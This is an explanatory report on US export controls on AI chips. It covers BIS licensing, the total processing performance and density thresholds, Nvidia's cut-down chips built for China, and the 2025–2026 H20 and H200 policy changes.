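# Export controls on chips and the technological lead: sub-threshold products, alternative routes and rising complexity

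## What export controls restrict and what it means to keep a lead

An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence to supply items, software or know-how to certain countries or firms, or for certain uses. Governments have long applied such rules to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States imposed broad controls on the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence and on the machines that make those chips. The main target was China, and the declared aim is to keep a lead in AI. Whether the controls achieve this is in dispute, partly because the rules keep changing and partly because "lead" has several meanings, and a lead in one sense can change independently of a lead in another.

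### Who writes the rules and how a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US controls on dual-use goods. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, unlike earlier statutes, has no expiry date. The State Department licenses weapons, and the Treasury runs sanctions. These roles overlap in practice. When BIS (2026) announced its newest chip rule in November, it credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's foreign-policy staff.

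An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, on which BIS gives each controlled item a number and a reason for control. Whether the sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. If it does, the exporter applies to BIS, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), each reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that disagrees with the decision can appeal through a series of committees and ultimately to the President. An exporter who is refused a licence can also appeal, including on the ground of foreign availability. If the buyer could readily get enough of a comparable item from a non-US source, the government may reverse the refusal. The rationale is that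 a control achieves little when the buyer can get the item elsewhere, and much of the present dispute is about how often that is so.

Exporters can sell a chip that requires a licence if the government approves their application, so the policy for judging applications can matter more than the list of controlled items. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the exporter persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits. In January 2026, *BIS's Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities (2026)* moved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a strong chip though not the company's best, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Among other conditions in the Federal Register text, the exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the chip and that an independent US laboratory has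 tested its performance. The H200 needed a licence both before and after the revision, but the outcome changed a great deal. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that from December 2025 through May 2026 the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies.

### Controls on items, on firms and on uses

Most chip controls depend on the item, and the buyer's identity hardly matters. BIS sets a control threshold, a measured value above which the item needs a licence for certain destinations. For chips, the main measure is total processing performance, a figure for computing speed. Such a rule is simple to apply, but it encourages manufacturers to build chips just under the limit. BIS can also add destinations, as it did in November 2026 with Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk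 that chips would be sent on to places such as China.

Other controls apply to named firms. BIS keeps an Entity List of people and organisations that it reasonably believes act, or may come to act, against US national security or foreign policy, and suppliers need a licence to sell them the items specified in each entry. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei has been on the list since 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts that Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese state consortium in November 2020, and that Honor could then buy from American suppliers again because BIS did not list it. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap in a name-based list with a rule covering any company at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule within two months, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User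 Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), a law firm's note, ties the suspension to a trade truce in which China suspended its own limits on rare earth exports, so such controls also serve as bargaining tools.

An end-use control depends on what an item will be used for, wherever it is sent. Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a top Nvidia chip could rent time on one in Singapore. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a large volume of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule requires no licence for the same chips if the data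 centre serves a French bank instead. It is hard to follow because it depends on what the seller knows. The seller has to find out who the data centre's customers are, who owns them, and whether either will change after delivery.

### From tools to models, and across borders

These controls apply to a chain of production. A few companies build the machines that make chips. The hardest to replace are the lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced kind. Designers such as Nvidia send their designs to foundries, factories that make chips for other firms, and the leading foundries are in Taiwan. Data centre operators link thousands of finished chips, and AI developers use that computing capacity, or compute, to train models. OpenAI used about 25,000 processors to train GPT-4, and xAI built a cluster of roughly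 100,000 in Memphis. BIS has written controls for every link in the chain, including one on trained models, which it issued in January 2025, never enforced and deleted in November 2026. A ban on chips affects the next data centre, but a ban on tools takes longer to work because factories keep the machines they already have.

Most of the physical supply chain lies outside the United States, so the rules have to cover goods that never enter the country. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* contains two main tests for this. Under the first, US rules apply to a foreign product if controlled US parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. The limit is 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries, including Cuba and Iran, and zero for some sensitive goods. Under the second, the foreign direct product rule, US rules can apply if the maker used certain American technology or software,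 or if an essential machine in the factory was itself made with such technology. In 2020 BIS used this test to cover chips that foreign factories made for Huawei. Under a broader version for chipmaking tools, a foreign machine can qualify because it contains a single chip from a factory that relies on such American technology, if the machine is bound for certain listed firms or for a plant in China that makes advanced chips.

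Washington can therefore claim legal authority over a great deal of Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese output, but it still needs those governments, because their customs officers watch the ports and their courts can compel the companies. The US regulations allow for this by lifting the zero limit for one class of chipmaking equipment if the exporting country controls the item itself. The allies have not always wanted to go as far as Washington. *Balancing the Ledger*, an assessment from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the first Dutch and Japanese rules covered fewer products than the American ones, did not name China, and let companies keep trading with it through overseas subsidiaries. Chinese chipmakers also stocked up on machines in the months before those rules took effect.

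Taiwan matters because a Chinese designer without a good factory at home could send its design to a Taiwanese one. BIS therefore requires foundries to treat advanced chips as controlled unless they come from trusted designers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that since November, designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries can qualify as trusted in a way that Israeli designers cannot.

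### What a lead is

There are at least four ways to measure one side's lead over another. The time lag is how long ago the leader had what the follower has today. The compute ratio compares the computing capacity each side can use for AI, often in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The production lead compares how much of that capacity each side's own factories can make in a year. The lead in model capability is the gap between the two sides' best AI models on the same tests.

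Take two imaginary countries, with invented figures:

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 3 | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time lag between best models | 12 months | 8 months | shrinks |
| Gap in model capability | 12 points | 16 points | grows |
| Installed compute, millions of H100-equivalents | 10 against 2.5 (4 to 1) | 50 against 10 (5 to 1) | grows |
| Own yearly chip output, same units | 5 against 0.2 (25 to 1) | 30 against 3 (10 to 1) | shrinks |

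The rows are consistent with one another. In year 1 the leader's models improve by one point a month, so a lag of twelve months is a gap of twelve points. By year 3 they improve by two points a month, so a lag of eight months is a gap of sixteen points. The follower has built factories from almost nothing, which sharply reduces the production ratio, but the leader has been filling data centres even faster. An official defending the controls can cite the second and third rows, and a critic can cite the other two.

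Estimates of national chip stocks are an imprecise measure of a lead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, roughly three to one. That count treats all chips as equal, though the American ones are faster on average, and it leaves out smuggled chips. More than half of the Chinese total, 2.69 million, were foreign chips that their makers had scaled down for China, so China was much further behind in production than in stock. Harithas argued that the right measure is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the best American one, rather than national totals, and thought it probably could for the time being.

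### Delay, denial and the change of 2022

An export control can aim to deny the target a capability, either permanently or for as long as it matters, or to delay the target, so that it gets the capability later and at a higher price. According to Harithas, the chip controls were clearly meant to delay, by raising the cost of competing until improvised methods no longer sufficed. Delay is worthwhile only if the leader uses the extra time or if the dangerous period happens to fall within it.

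Measuring a delay requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the control or with a different one. Suppose the follower's best models trail by eight months. If they would have trailed by six months anyway, the control has added two months to the lead. If Chinese firms would otherwise have kept buying American chips, and the control pushed them to build a rival industry, it may shorten the lead in the long run. The counterfactual is hard to settle here because China's drive for its own chip industry is older than the controls. Beijing published a national plan in 2014 with the goal of a world-leading industry by 2030.

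For decades, the American premise was that a modest technological lead was enough. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, rejected that premise in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first big chip rules (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He described the old approach as a "sliding scale" on which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He also cited the controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine as proof that such measures could impose costs on an adversary as well as prevent a sale.

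If a two-generation lead is enough, a regulator can release an older chip each time a better one appears, and American firms keep the revenue. If the lead should be as large as possible, there is never a reason to release anything, and the gap between the chips China may buy and the best ones that exist widens every year. Policy since then has not kept to Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead. Licences for the H200, a good chip but not the best, look much more like the sliding scale, while the November 2026 rule on rented computing moves back towards his goal.

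### The case for controls, in five premises

Put as an argument, the case for a chip control runs as follows.

1. The follower needs the controlled item. If Chinese laboratories found ways to train strong models with far less compute, a control on chips would matter less. See "Routes to frontier AI under the chip controls".

2. The threshold covers the item. A rule that lets through a slightly slower chip of nearly the same use has missed its object. See "How a performance threshold for chips is defined" and the two discussions of threshold-hugging that follow it.

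3. No other route is good enough. A route is one complete combination of components and methods that yields the capability, and a substitute does not have to be as good as the original, only good enough for the purpose. See "Why several routes to the same technology weaken a control", and "Earlier cases" for the Soviet record.

4. The follower cannot soon make the item itself. Opinion splits sharply here. Ansgar Baums, in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), argued that no firm's technical secrets protect it for long and that a ban mostly creates a motive to replace the banned thing. Industry insiders whom CSIS quoted in its earlier assessment did not expect China to build machines like ASML's in the foreseeable future. See "Whether growing technological complexity protects the leader".

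5. The leader does not lose more than it gains. Chip companies pay for research out of sales, and China is the largest customer of many of them. Baums cites an estimate of $83 billion a year in lost US sales, but that assumes the loss of the entire Chinese market, which no chip rule has required. The estimate Baums gives for makers of chipmaking equipment alone is $1.4 to 5.2 billion. See "Effects of controls on innovation in both countries".

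If the first four premises hold, the follower is slower than it would have been. Because a lead is a difference between two parties, the fifth premise is also needed to conclude that the lead is larger than it would otherwise be. That conclusion is discussed in the section "Whether the lead has held". Each premise can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and if one partly fails, the control can still delay the follower, but for less time.

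BIS can fix a badly drawn threshold. In October 2023, a year after the first chip rules, it redrew its thresholds to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them. But if developers find cheaper training methods or China builds a working lithography machine, BIS cannot undo those advances by amending the Commerce Control List.

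## How a performance threshold for chips is defined

BIS wants to keep Chinese developers from training and running powerful AI models. Nobody can measure a chip's usefulness for AI at the border, but an exporter can measure how fast it calculates. The chip rules therefore use speed as a stand-in for usefulness, although a faster chip is not always more useful.

### Why regulators use a number

With a numerical limit, a company can work out before a sale whether it needs a licence, and an enforcement officer with the same specifications should reach the same answer. If BIS had instead required a licence for any chip useful for advanced AI, exporters would have had to guess how an official would judge each product. Manufacturers sometimes do the calculation for their customers. AMD (2026) lists the score of each of its server processors under Adjusted Peak Performance, an older American formula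 for computers.

A performance threshold works only if everyone calculates performance in the same way. The first chip rule, in October 2022, limited operations per second multiplied by bit length, but exporters complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an operation. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) conceded that the calculation was ambiguous and supplied a formula. It also exempted chips below a certain speed if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, so a chip's legal status can depend on its marketing as well as its performance.

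Any performance threshold will miss some useful chips and catch some harmless ones. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think this is tolerable. They argue that the October 2023 revision of the US export controls covered the relevant chips well enough that smuggling replaced legal avoidance. That seems generous, since Nvidia then sold the H20, which fell just under the new limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adopts the same US criteria for convenience but is more doubtful, arguing that they would fail if developers learned to pool large numbers of gaming chips for training.

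### The two measures

Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's peak speed adjusted for the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip performs per second, in trillions. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what it does when it trains or runs a neural network. Chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the speed on a datasheet usually equals 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers can usually perform 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying the speed in trillions by the bit length gives 4,800 in both cases. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

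Exporters must use the chip's theoretical peak performance, taking the highest value that the manufacturer advertises. If the chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Many AI chips can double their speed on suitable ("sparse") data by skipping zeros, but BIS uses the figure without that gain.

The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

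The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only silicon with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in modern chips, counts towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the performance density by adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors.

BIS introduced density to stop customers from buying many small chips that together match a restricted one. Suppose Nvidia cut its H100 design, which has a TPP of 15,824, into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have a quarter of the silicon, so its density would stay at 19.4, far above any density limit in the October 2023 rule. Those limits are in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, as follows. A chip falls under the entry if it meets any one row.

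| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Paragraph a covers the strongest data-centre chips, which need a licence for China. For weaker chips, in paragraph b, the 2023 rule let exporters notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection instead of applying for a licence. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes this as a grey zone, and notes that density replaced interconnect speed as the second measure. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it had both a score of 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by slowing the links without reducing processing speed.

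Chips that score below 1,600 fall outside both paragraphs, whatever their density. If Nvidia divided the H100 into ten equal chips, each would score 1,582 and avoid the controls in those paragraphs. A buyer would then have to link ten small chips, each with its own memory, to do the work of one, and BIS presumably thought this too awkward to be worthwhile.

### Four Nvidia chips

The A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. The 8-bit figure, 624 trillion, gives the same result. The chip therefore meets a.1, though by only 4 per cent. Its die measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04 and it also meets a.2.

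Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, but this assumes sparse data. The dense figure is 989 trillion, and 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the a.1 limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, uses the same two numbers to define an H100-equivalent. The die measures 814 square millimetres, so the performance density is 15,824 / 814 = 19.4.

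The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and better memory. Neither measure includes memory, so its TPP and density are identical.

The H20 also uses the full-size H100 die, but Nvidia disabled most of the computing capacity. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.91. It clearly misses a.1. It has enough TPP for a.2 and b.2 but not enough density. It has enough density for b.1 but falls 32 points short of the required TPP. So the H20 needed no licence under 3A090, although the government later required one by a separate order.

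| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations per second, trillions | TPP | Die area, mm² | Density | Result under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | paragraph a |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | paragraph a |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | paragraph a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | outside |

The H20 falls outside b.2 only because its die is large. If Nvidia had put the same computing speed on a die of 740 square millimetres or less, the density would have reached 3.2, the b.2 threshold. The density measure was meant to catch small, efficient chips, but it also gives designers a reason to leave silicon idle.

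### What speed leaves out

Two hypothetical chips have dies of equal size and a TPP of 4,000 each, or 500 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Chip A reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second but exchanges data with other chips at only 50. Chip B reads its memory at 500 gigabytes a second and exchanges data with other chips at 900. The 3A090 thresholds treat both chips the same despite these differences.

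Suppose chips A and B each run a language model with 50 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model. At 8 bits each, the parameters fill 50 gigabytes. The chip has to read all of them from memory to produce each new piece of text, so chip A can give a user at most 80 pieces a second and chip B only 10. Memory speed limits both chips. Each piece takes roughly 100 billion operations, so both could calculate 5,000 pieces a second if the memory were fast enough. An operator can make better use of chip B by serving many users from a single read of the parameters, but each user still gets at most 10 pieces a second.

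For training, however, chip B is faster. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which have to share their results after each step. Suppose each step takes one second of calculation on either chip, and each chip must then exchange 100 gigabytes. Chip A spends two seconds on the exchange and chip B about a ninth of a second, so chip B trains the model about 2.7 times as fast. Memory speed matters less in training because the chip does a lot of arithmetic on the data it reads. In practice, engineers overlap calculation and exchange, which reduces chip A's disadvantage.

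Real chips differ in the same way. The H200 matches the H100 on both legal measures but has 141 gigabytes of memory, against the H100's 80, and reads it about 40 per cent faster. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but reads its memory faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350. By the arithmetic above, the H20 can answer a single user faster than the H100 if the model fits in its memory.

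The number of chips a legal threshold allows depends on what it measures. The draft treaty would monitor any cluster with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Fourteen H20s, with 96 gigabytes each, would exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. If the limit covered only speed, a buyer could have 106 H20s without being monitored. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes thresholds for speed, memory bandwidth and interconnect together, with regular updates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved American policy part of the way toward this in the H200 decision by setting a ceiling on memory bandwidth in addition to the one on TPP.

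TPP also measures a single chip, but buyers rarely want just one. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), export controls assume that someone can stop restricted buyers from combining weaker chips or renting equivalent capacity, but provide no means of stopping them. Density thresholds address small, efficient chips but not a customer who orders a hundred thousand H20s. Regulators can add up TPP across chips, as they did in a January 2025 rule that capped many countries at 790 million TPP, or nearly 50,000 H100s according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. BIS never enforced that rule. The November 2026 rule on rented computing applies above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

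The formula also leaves out software. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) attribute much of Nvidia's success to its programming platform, CUDA, which they judge to be more efficient and better supported by other software than AMD's and Intel's equivalents. A rival chip with the same TPP may therefore be less useful to a developer. They also note that the advertised peak depends on a clock speed that a chip can hold only for a limited time, so TPP overstates the speed a chip can sustain.

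### How fast the frontier moves away from the line

BIS set the threshold at 4,800 in 2022 and kept it in the revisions of 2023 and January 2025, while chips continued to improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre processors released from 2007 to 2025. They fitted an exponential curve to each feature, which assumes a constant percentage growth each year. Peak speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit operations and every 1.67 years for 32-bit ones. Memory grew more slowly, doubling in size every 3.29 years and in bandwidth every 3.41.

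At those rates, 16-bit speed would grow by a factor of more than 100 over ten years, and memory bandwidth by a factor of less than 8. As the gap widens, memory bandwidth limits more of a chip's work, and a threshold based on calculation speed alone becomes a worse guide to what the chip can do.

The 1.43-year doubling time may overstate future growth because it includes gains from one-time changes. Nvidia added 16-bit hardware in 2016 and special units for AI arithmetic in 2017, and Del Sozzo and colleagues credit these additions with roughly a tenfold gain. The research group Epoch AI studied 170 devices from several makers and treated the special units separately. It found that 16-bit speed grew 36 per cent a year, against 62 per cent in the MIT study. At Epoch's rate, speed doubles in about two and a quarter years. Del Sozzo and colleagues defend their focus on Nvidia's data-centre chips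 on the ground that most AI developers use them. BIS is also chiefly trying to restrict those chips, so theirs is probably the better series for this purpose.

Whichever rate is right, a regulator has to decide whether the line should move as well. A fixed threshold stays at the same TPP. An indexed threshold is a set fraction of the best chip on the market. Starting from an invented best chip of 50,000 TPP and a limit of 5,000, and doubling every 1.43 years, the two work out like this:

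| Years from start | Best chip | Fixed limit | Gap | Indexed limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10 times | 5,000 | 10 times |
| 1.43 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 20 times | 10,000 | 10 times |
| 2.86 | 200,000 | 5,000 | 40 times | 20,000 | 10 times |
| 4.29 | 400,000 | 5,000 | 80 times | 40,000 | 10 times |

The follower's buyers fall steadily further behind under the fixed limit. Under the indexed limit they stay ten times behind, but after about four years and nine months they can buy a chip as powerful as the best one at the start. An indexed limit is therefore a time lag, equal to the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings in the ratio (here 1.43 years × 3.32). The indexed limit is the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected.

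Whether an indexed limit is enough depends on what the regulator fears. If the danger is that the follower's AI will become too strong for the leader's defences, only the ratio between the two sides matters, and an indexed limit is enough. Aarne and Petrie lean this way. They argue that better algorithms also help those with the most compute, who can use their stronger models for defence, so it is enough to govern a moving frontier. But if some level of capability is dangerous in itself, for instance in weapons design, a chip that is strong enough today will still be strong enough in five years, and better algorithms will let its owner do more with it. An indexed limit would eventually allow that chip to be exported.

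Ordinary products improve until they reach a fixed limit. BIS wrote its 2023 exemption for chips outside the data centre so that the new limits would not catch more and more of them over time, and Nvidia's best gaming card had already passed 4,800 by then. BIS also promised to re-evaluate its parameters. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying of the H200 decision, "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology." That decision moved the effective limit without changing the threshold, and it did not index the limit to anything.

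### The size of the permitted gap

Del Sozzo and colleagues also calculated how far the rules set foreign buyers back by comparing each year's best chip with the best that Nvidia could export. At the end of 2025, the best chip was the B300, with a TPP of 56,000. The best exportable chip under the 2025 limits was the H20, a gap of 23.6 times. Allowing exports of the H200, as Washington was then proposing, would reduce the gap to 3.54 times. Both ratios match the TPP figures worked out above. The smaller gap now applies to Chinese firms that obtain a licence for the H200.

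The smaller ratio also happens to equal the one found for the 2022 rule. That rule allowed Nvidia to sell China the H800, which had the H100's speed but slower links. The H200 has full-speed links, so the two situations differ for anyone who trains large models, but a TPP ratio does not measure link speed.

The B300's score is based on 4-bit operations, of which the chip performs 14,000 trillion a second. At 8 bits it performs 4,500 trillion, for a score of 36,000. Under the rule, exporters must use the higher score. For a developer who needs 8-bit precision, the B300 outperforms the H20 by a factor of about 15 rather than 23.6, and the H200 by a factor of about 2.3 rather than 3.54.

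The gap narrows further when price is taken into account. The B300 provides 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. A buyer with a large enough budget can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, but this also requires more electricity and networking, and the 5.16 figure doesn't include those costs.

Del Sozzo and colleagues base the calculation on two stated assumptions, that the controls work and that no company outside their reach develops and sells comparable chips. They doubt that any such gap lasts long, and cite Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery from rivals during the industrial revolution. Their comparison with Huawei casts doubt on the second assumption. They describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so a Chinese laboratory with a supply of 910Cs was much closer to 3.54 times behind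 than to 23.6, with or without the H200. Few laboratories could get that supply, because Huawei's production capacity in 2025 was 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's, and Del Sozzo and colleagues expect the share to fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027.

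## Chips designed to fall just below the threshold

Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market and deliberately kept it 32 points below the limit. Designing, buying or reporting a product so that it falls just below a control threshold is called threshold-hugging, and it is legal if the figures are true.

Advanced chips also reach China through smuggling, false reporting and licensed sales. Smugglers move chips that need a licence and hide where they are going. Sellers who report falsely use paperwork that puts a chip below the limit when it is above it. In a licensed sale, the chip is openly above the limit and the government has approved the sale. Prosecutors can pursue smugglers and forgers, but they have no case against a company that ships a chip the rules allow, so only BIS can address those shipments, by changing the rule.

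### Why a seller builds to the limit

Suppose a chip of performance x earns its maker 10x in a given market. The government then requires a licence for chips with performance above 100. The maker expects to keep only a fifth of its sales of those chips, because officials will refuse some applications and some customers will give up waiting. A chip above the limit would then earn 2x.

| Performance | Earnings before the rule | Earnings after the rule |
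|---|---|---|
| 90 | 900 | 900 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 101 | 1,010 | 202 |
| 300 | 3,000 | 600 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 600 | 6,000 | 1,200 |

A chip with a performance of exactly 100 earns its maker 1,000, but one extra point cuts that income by four fifths. Income doesn't return to 1,000 until performance reaches 500. Economists call such a drop a notch and expect products to bunch just below it.

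The range above the threshold in which a chip earns less than one built to the limit depends on how many sales are licensed. It ends at 200 if half are approved and at 2,000 if one in twenty is. Stricter licensing above the threshold therefore makes it more attractive to design chips just below it. Under a presumption of denial, hardly any sales are approved, and building to the limit is almost the only way to stay in the market.

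The model includes revenue but not costs. A cut-down chip can cost as much to make as the full one (the H20 uses the same large die as the H100), and a maker short of factory capacity might prefer to use it for customers elsewhere. The model also treats performance as one number, whereas a real chip has several, only some of which a rule covers. The maker will therefore cut whichever controlled feature its customers value least and keep or improve the rest.

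### Slower links: the A800 and H800

Because the October 2022 rule caught only chips that had both high processing speed and fast links to other chips, Nvidia kept the speed and slowed the links. The A800 was an A100 with its links cut from 600 gigabytes a second to 400, and the H800 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400. Both kept the memory of the originals. Baums noted for the Stimson Center that Intel also developed a chip for the Chinese market.

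The cut slowed the buyer's training only a little. In the earlier example of a training step with one second of calculation followed by an exchange of 100 gigabytes, an H100 finishes in 1.11 seconds and an H800 in 1.25, so the run takes about an eighth longer on H800s. The delay grows if the chips have to exchange more data, but engineers can rewrite their software to exchange less. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained on H800s, did a good deal of this (see "Routes to frontier AI under the chip controls").

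In its October 2023 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that certain uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. It removed the interconnect test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls because their computing scores exceeded the 4,800 limit. It also put weaker chips into a lower tier on the ground that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still train large systems with them. This is an unusual admission for a rule based on the speed of a single chip, since an actor with enough money could train large systems with almost any chip.

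BIS took a year to respond to the A800 and H800, while Nvidia took about a month to respond to BIS. According to Baums, the press was reporting by November 2023 that Chinese customers were testing a new line of Nvidia chips. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the rules might change at least annually. At that pace, a chip designed to fall just below the threshold can be sold for most of a year before the rules change, which is long enough for a customer to fill a data centre.

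### Less calculation, more memory: the H20

Under the 2023 limits, a large chip had to calculate slowly to avoid needing some form of authorisation. Nvidia therefore reduced the H20's calculating speed but gave it fast memory, which the formula ignores. Because the new rules dropped the interconnect test, Nvidia could also restore the links between chips to the full 900 gigabytes a second. The H20 was thus poor for training large models but good for running models already trained.

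The H100 is 3.3 to 6.69 times as fast as the H20, depending on the number format, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. The H20 still sold very well in China because it outperformed most of the processors that Chinese firms could make in volume, and because customers wanted to stay with Nvidia's CUDA software.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence after all, without changing the thresholds. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a particular product by writing to the company, and it did this for the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025), the stated reason was the risk that the H20 would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. This makes some sense, because BIS defines a supercomputer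 by the speed of the whole machine (for instance, 200 petaflops in single precision within 41,600 cubic feet) and has controlled that end use since 2022, so a buyer can build a controlled machine entirely from uncontrolled chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, later argued that Tencent had probably done so. He pointed to reports that the company had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, which he thought would have taken a cluster above the 200-petaflop line.

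The government had told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely, but it dropped the ban three months later, in July. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales in exchange for export approvals. In Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025), former officials objected that the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge for considering a licence application. The Congressional Research Service recorded that others were more worried about the precedent, because earlier administrations had refused to bargain with China over security controls.

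After this episode the threshold was a weaker guide to what a company could sell. The H20 needed a licence even though it was below the threshold, and its successor on the Chinese market got one despite being far above it.

### The H200 and a second line

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, with the US government taking 25 per cent. According to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025), his reason was that the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips. The H200 is the same chip that American customers bought, not a cut-down version, and its TPP is 6.7 times the H20's.

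The January 2026 rule formalised this decision. BIS kept the old thresholds and added higher limits, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. Chips between the old thresholds and the new limits still need a licence but get case-by-case review. The H200 is at about three quarters of each new limit. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, performs 1,307 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 20,912, which is 0.4 per cent below the limit. The simplest explanation is that BIS set the limit to admit this chip, whereas in earlier rounds Nvidia had designed its chips to meet the limits.

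BIS also tried to prevent another chip like the H20. An eligible chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reads this as excluding designs made solely for export. The applicant must explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch. The compulsory laboratory test also makes false reporting harder.

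Other conditions limit quantity and use. The total computing power of a chip model exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count starts at the model's launch, so the allowance does not shrink when Americans move on to newer chips. The exporter must also show that the order will not take factory capacity from American customers. Military users may not have the chips or access them remotely, and the buyer must screen its own customers.

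The chips must also pass through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan. In the same week, the White House put a 25 per cent tariff on imported chips in this performance range but exempted chips for most uses within the country. The tariff lets the government collect its 25 per cent share. It probably appealed after the argument over the 15 per cent deal because a tariff is not a charge for a licence.

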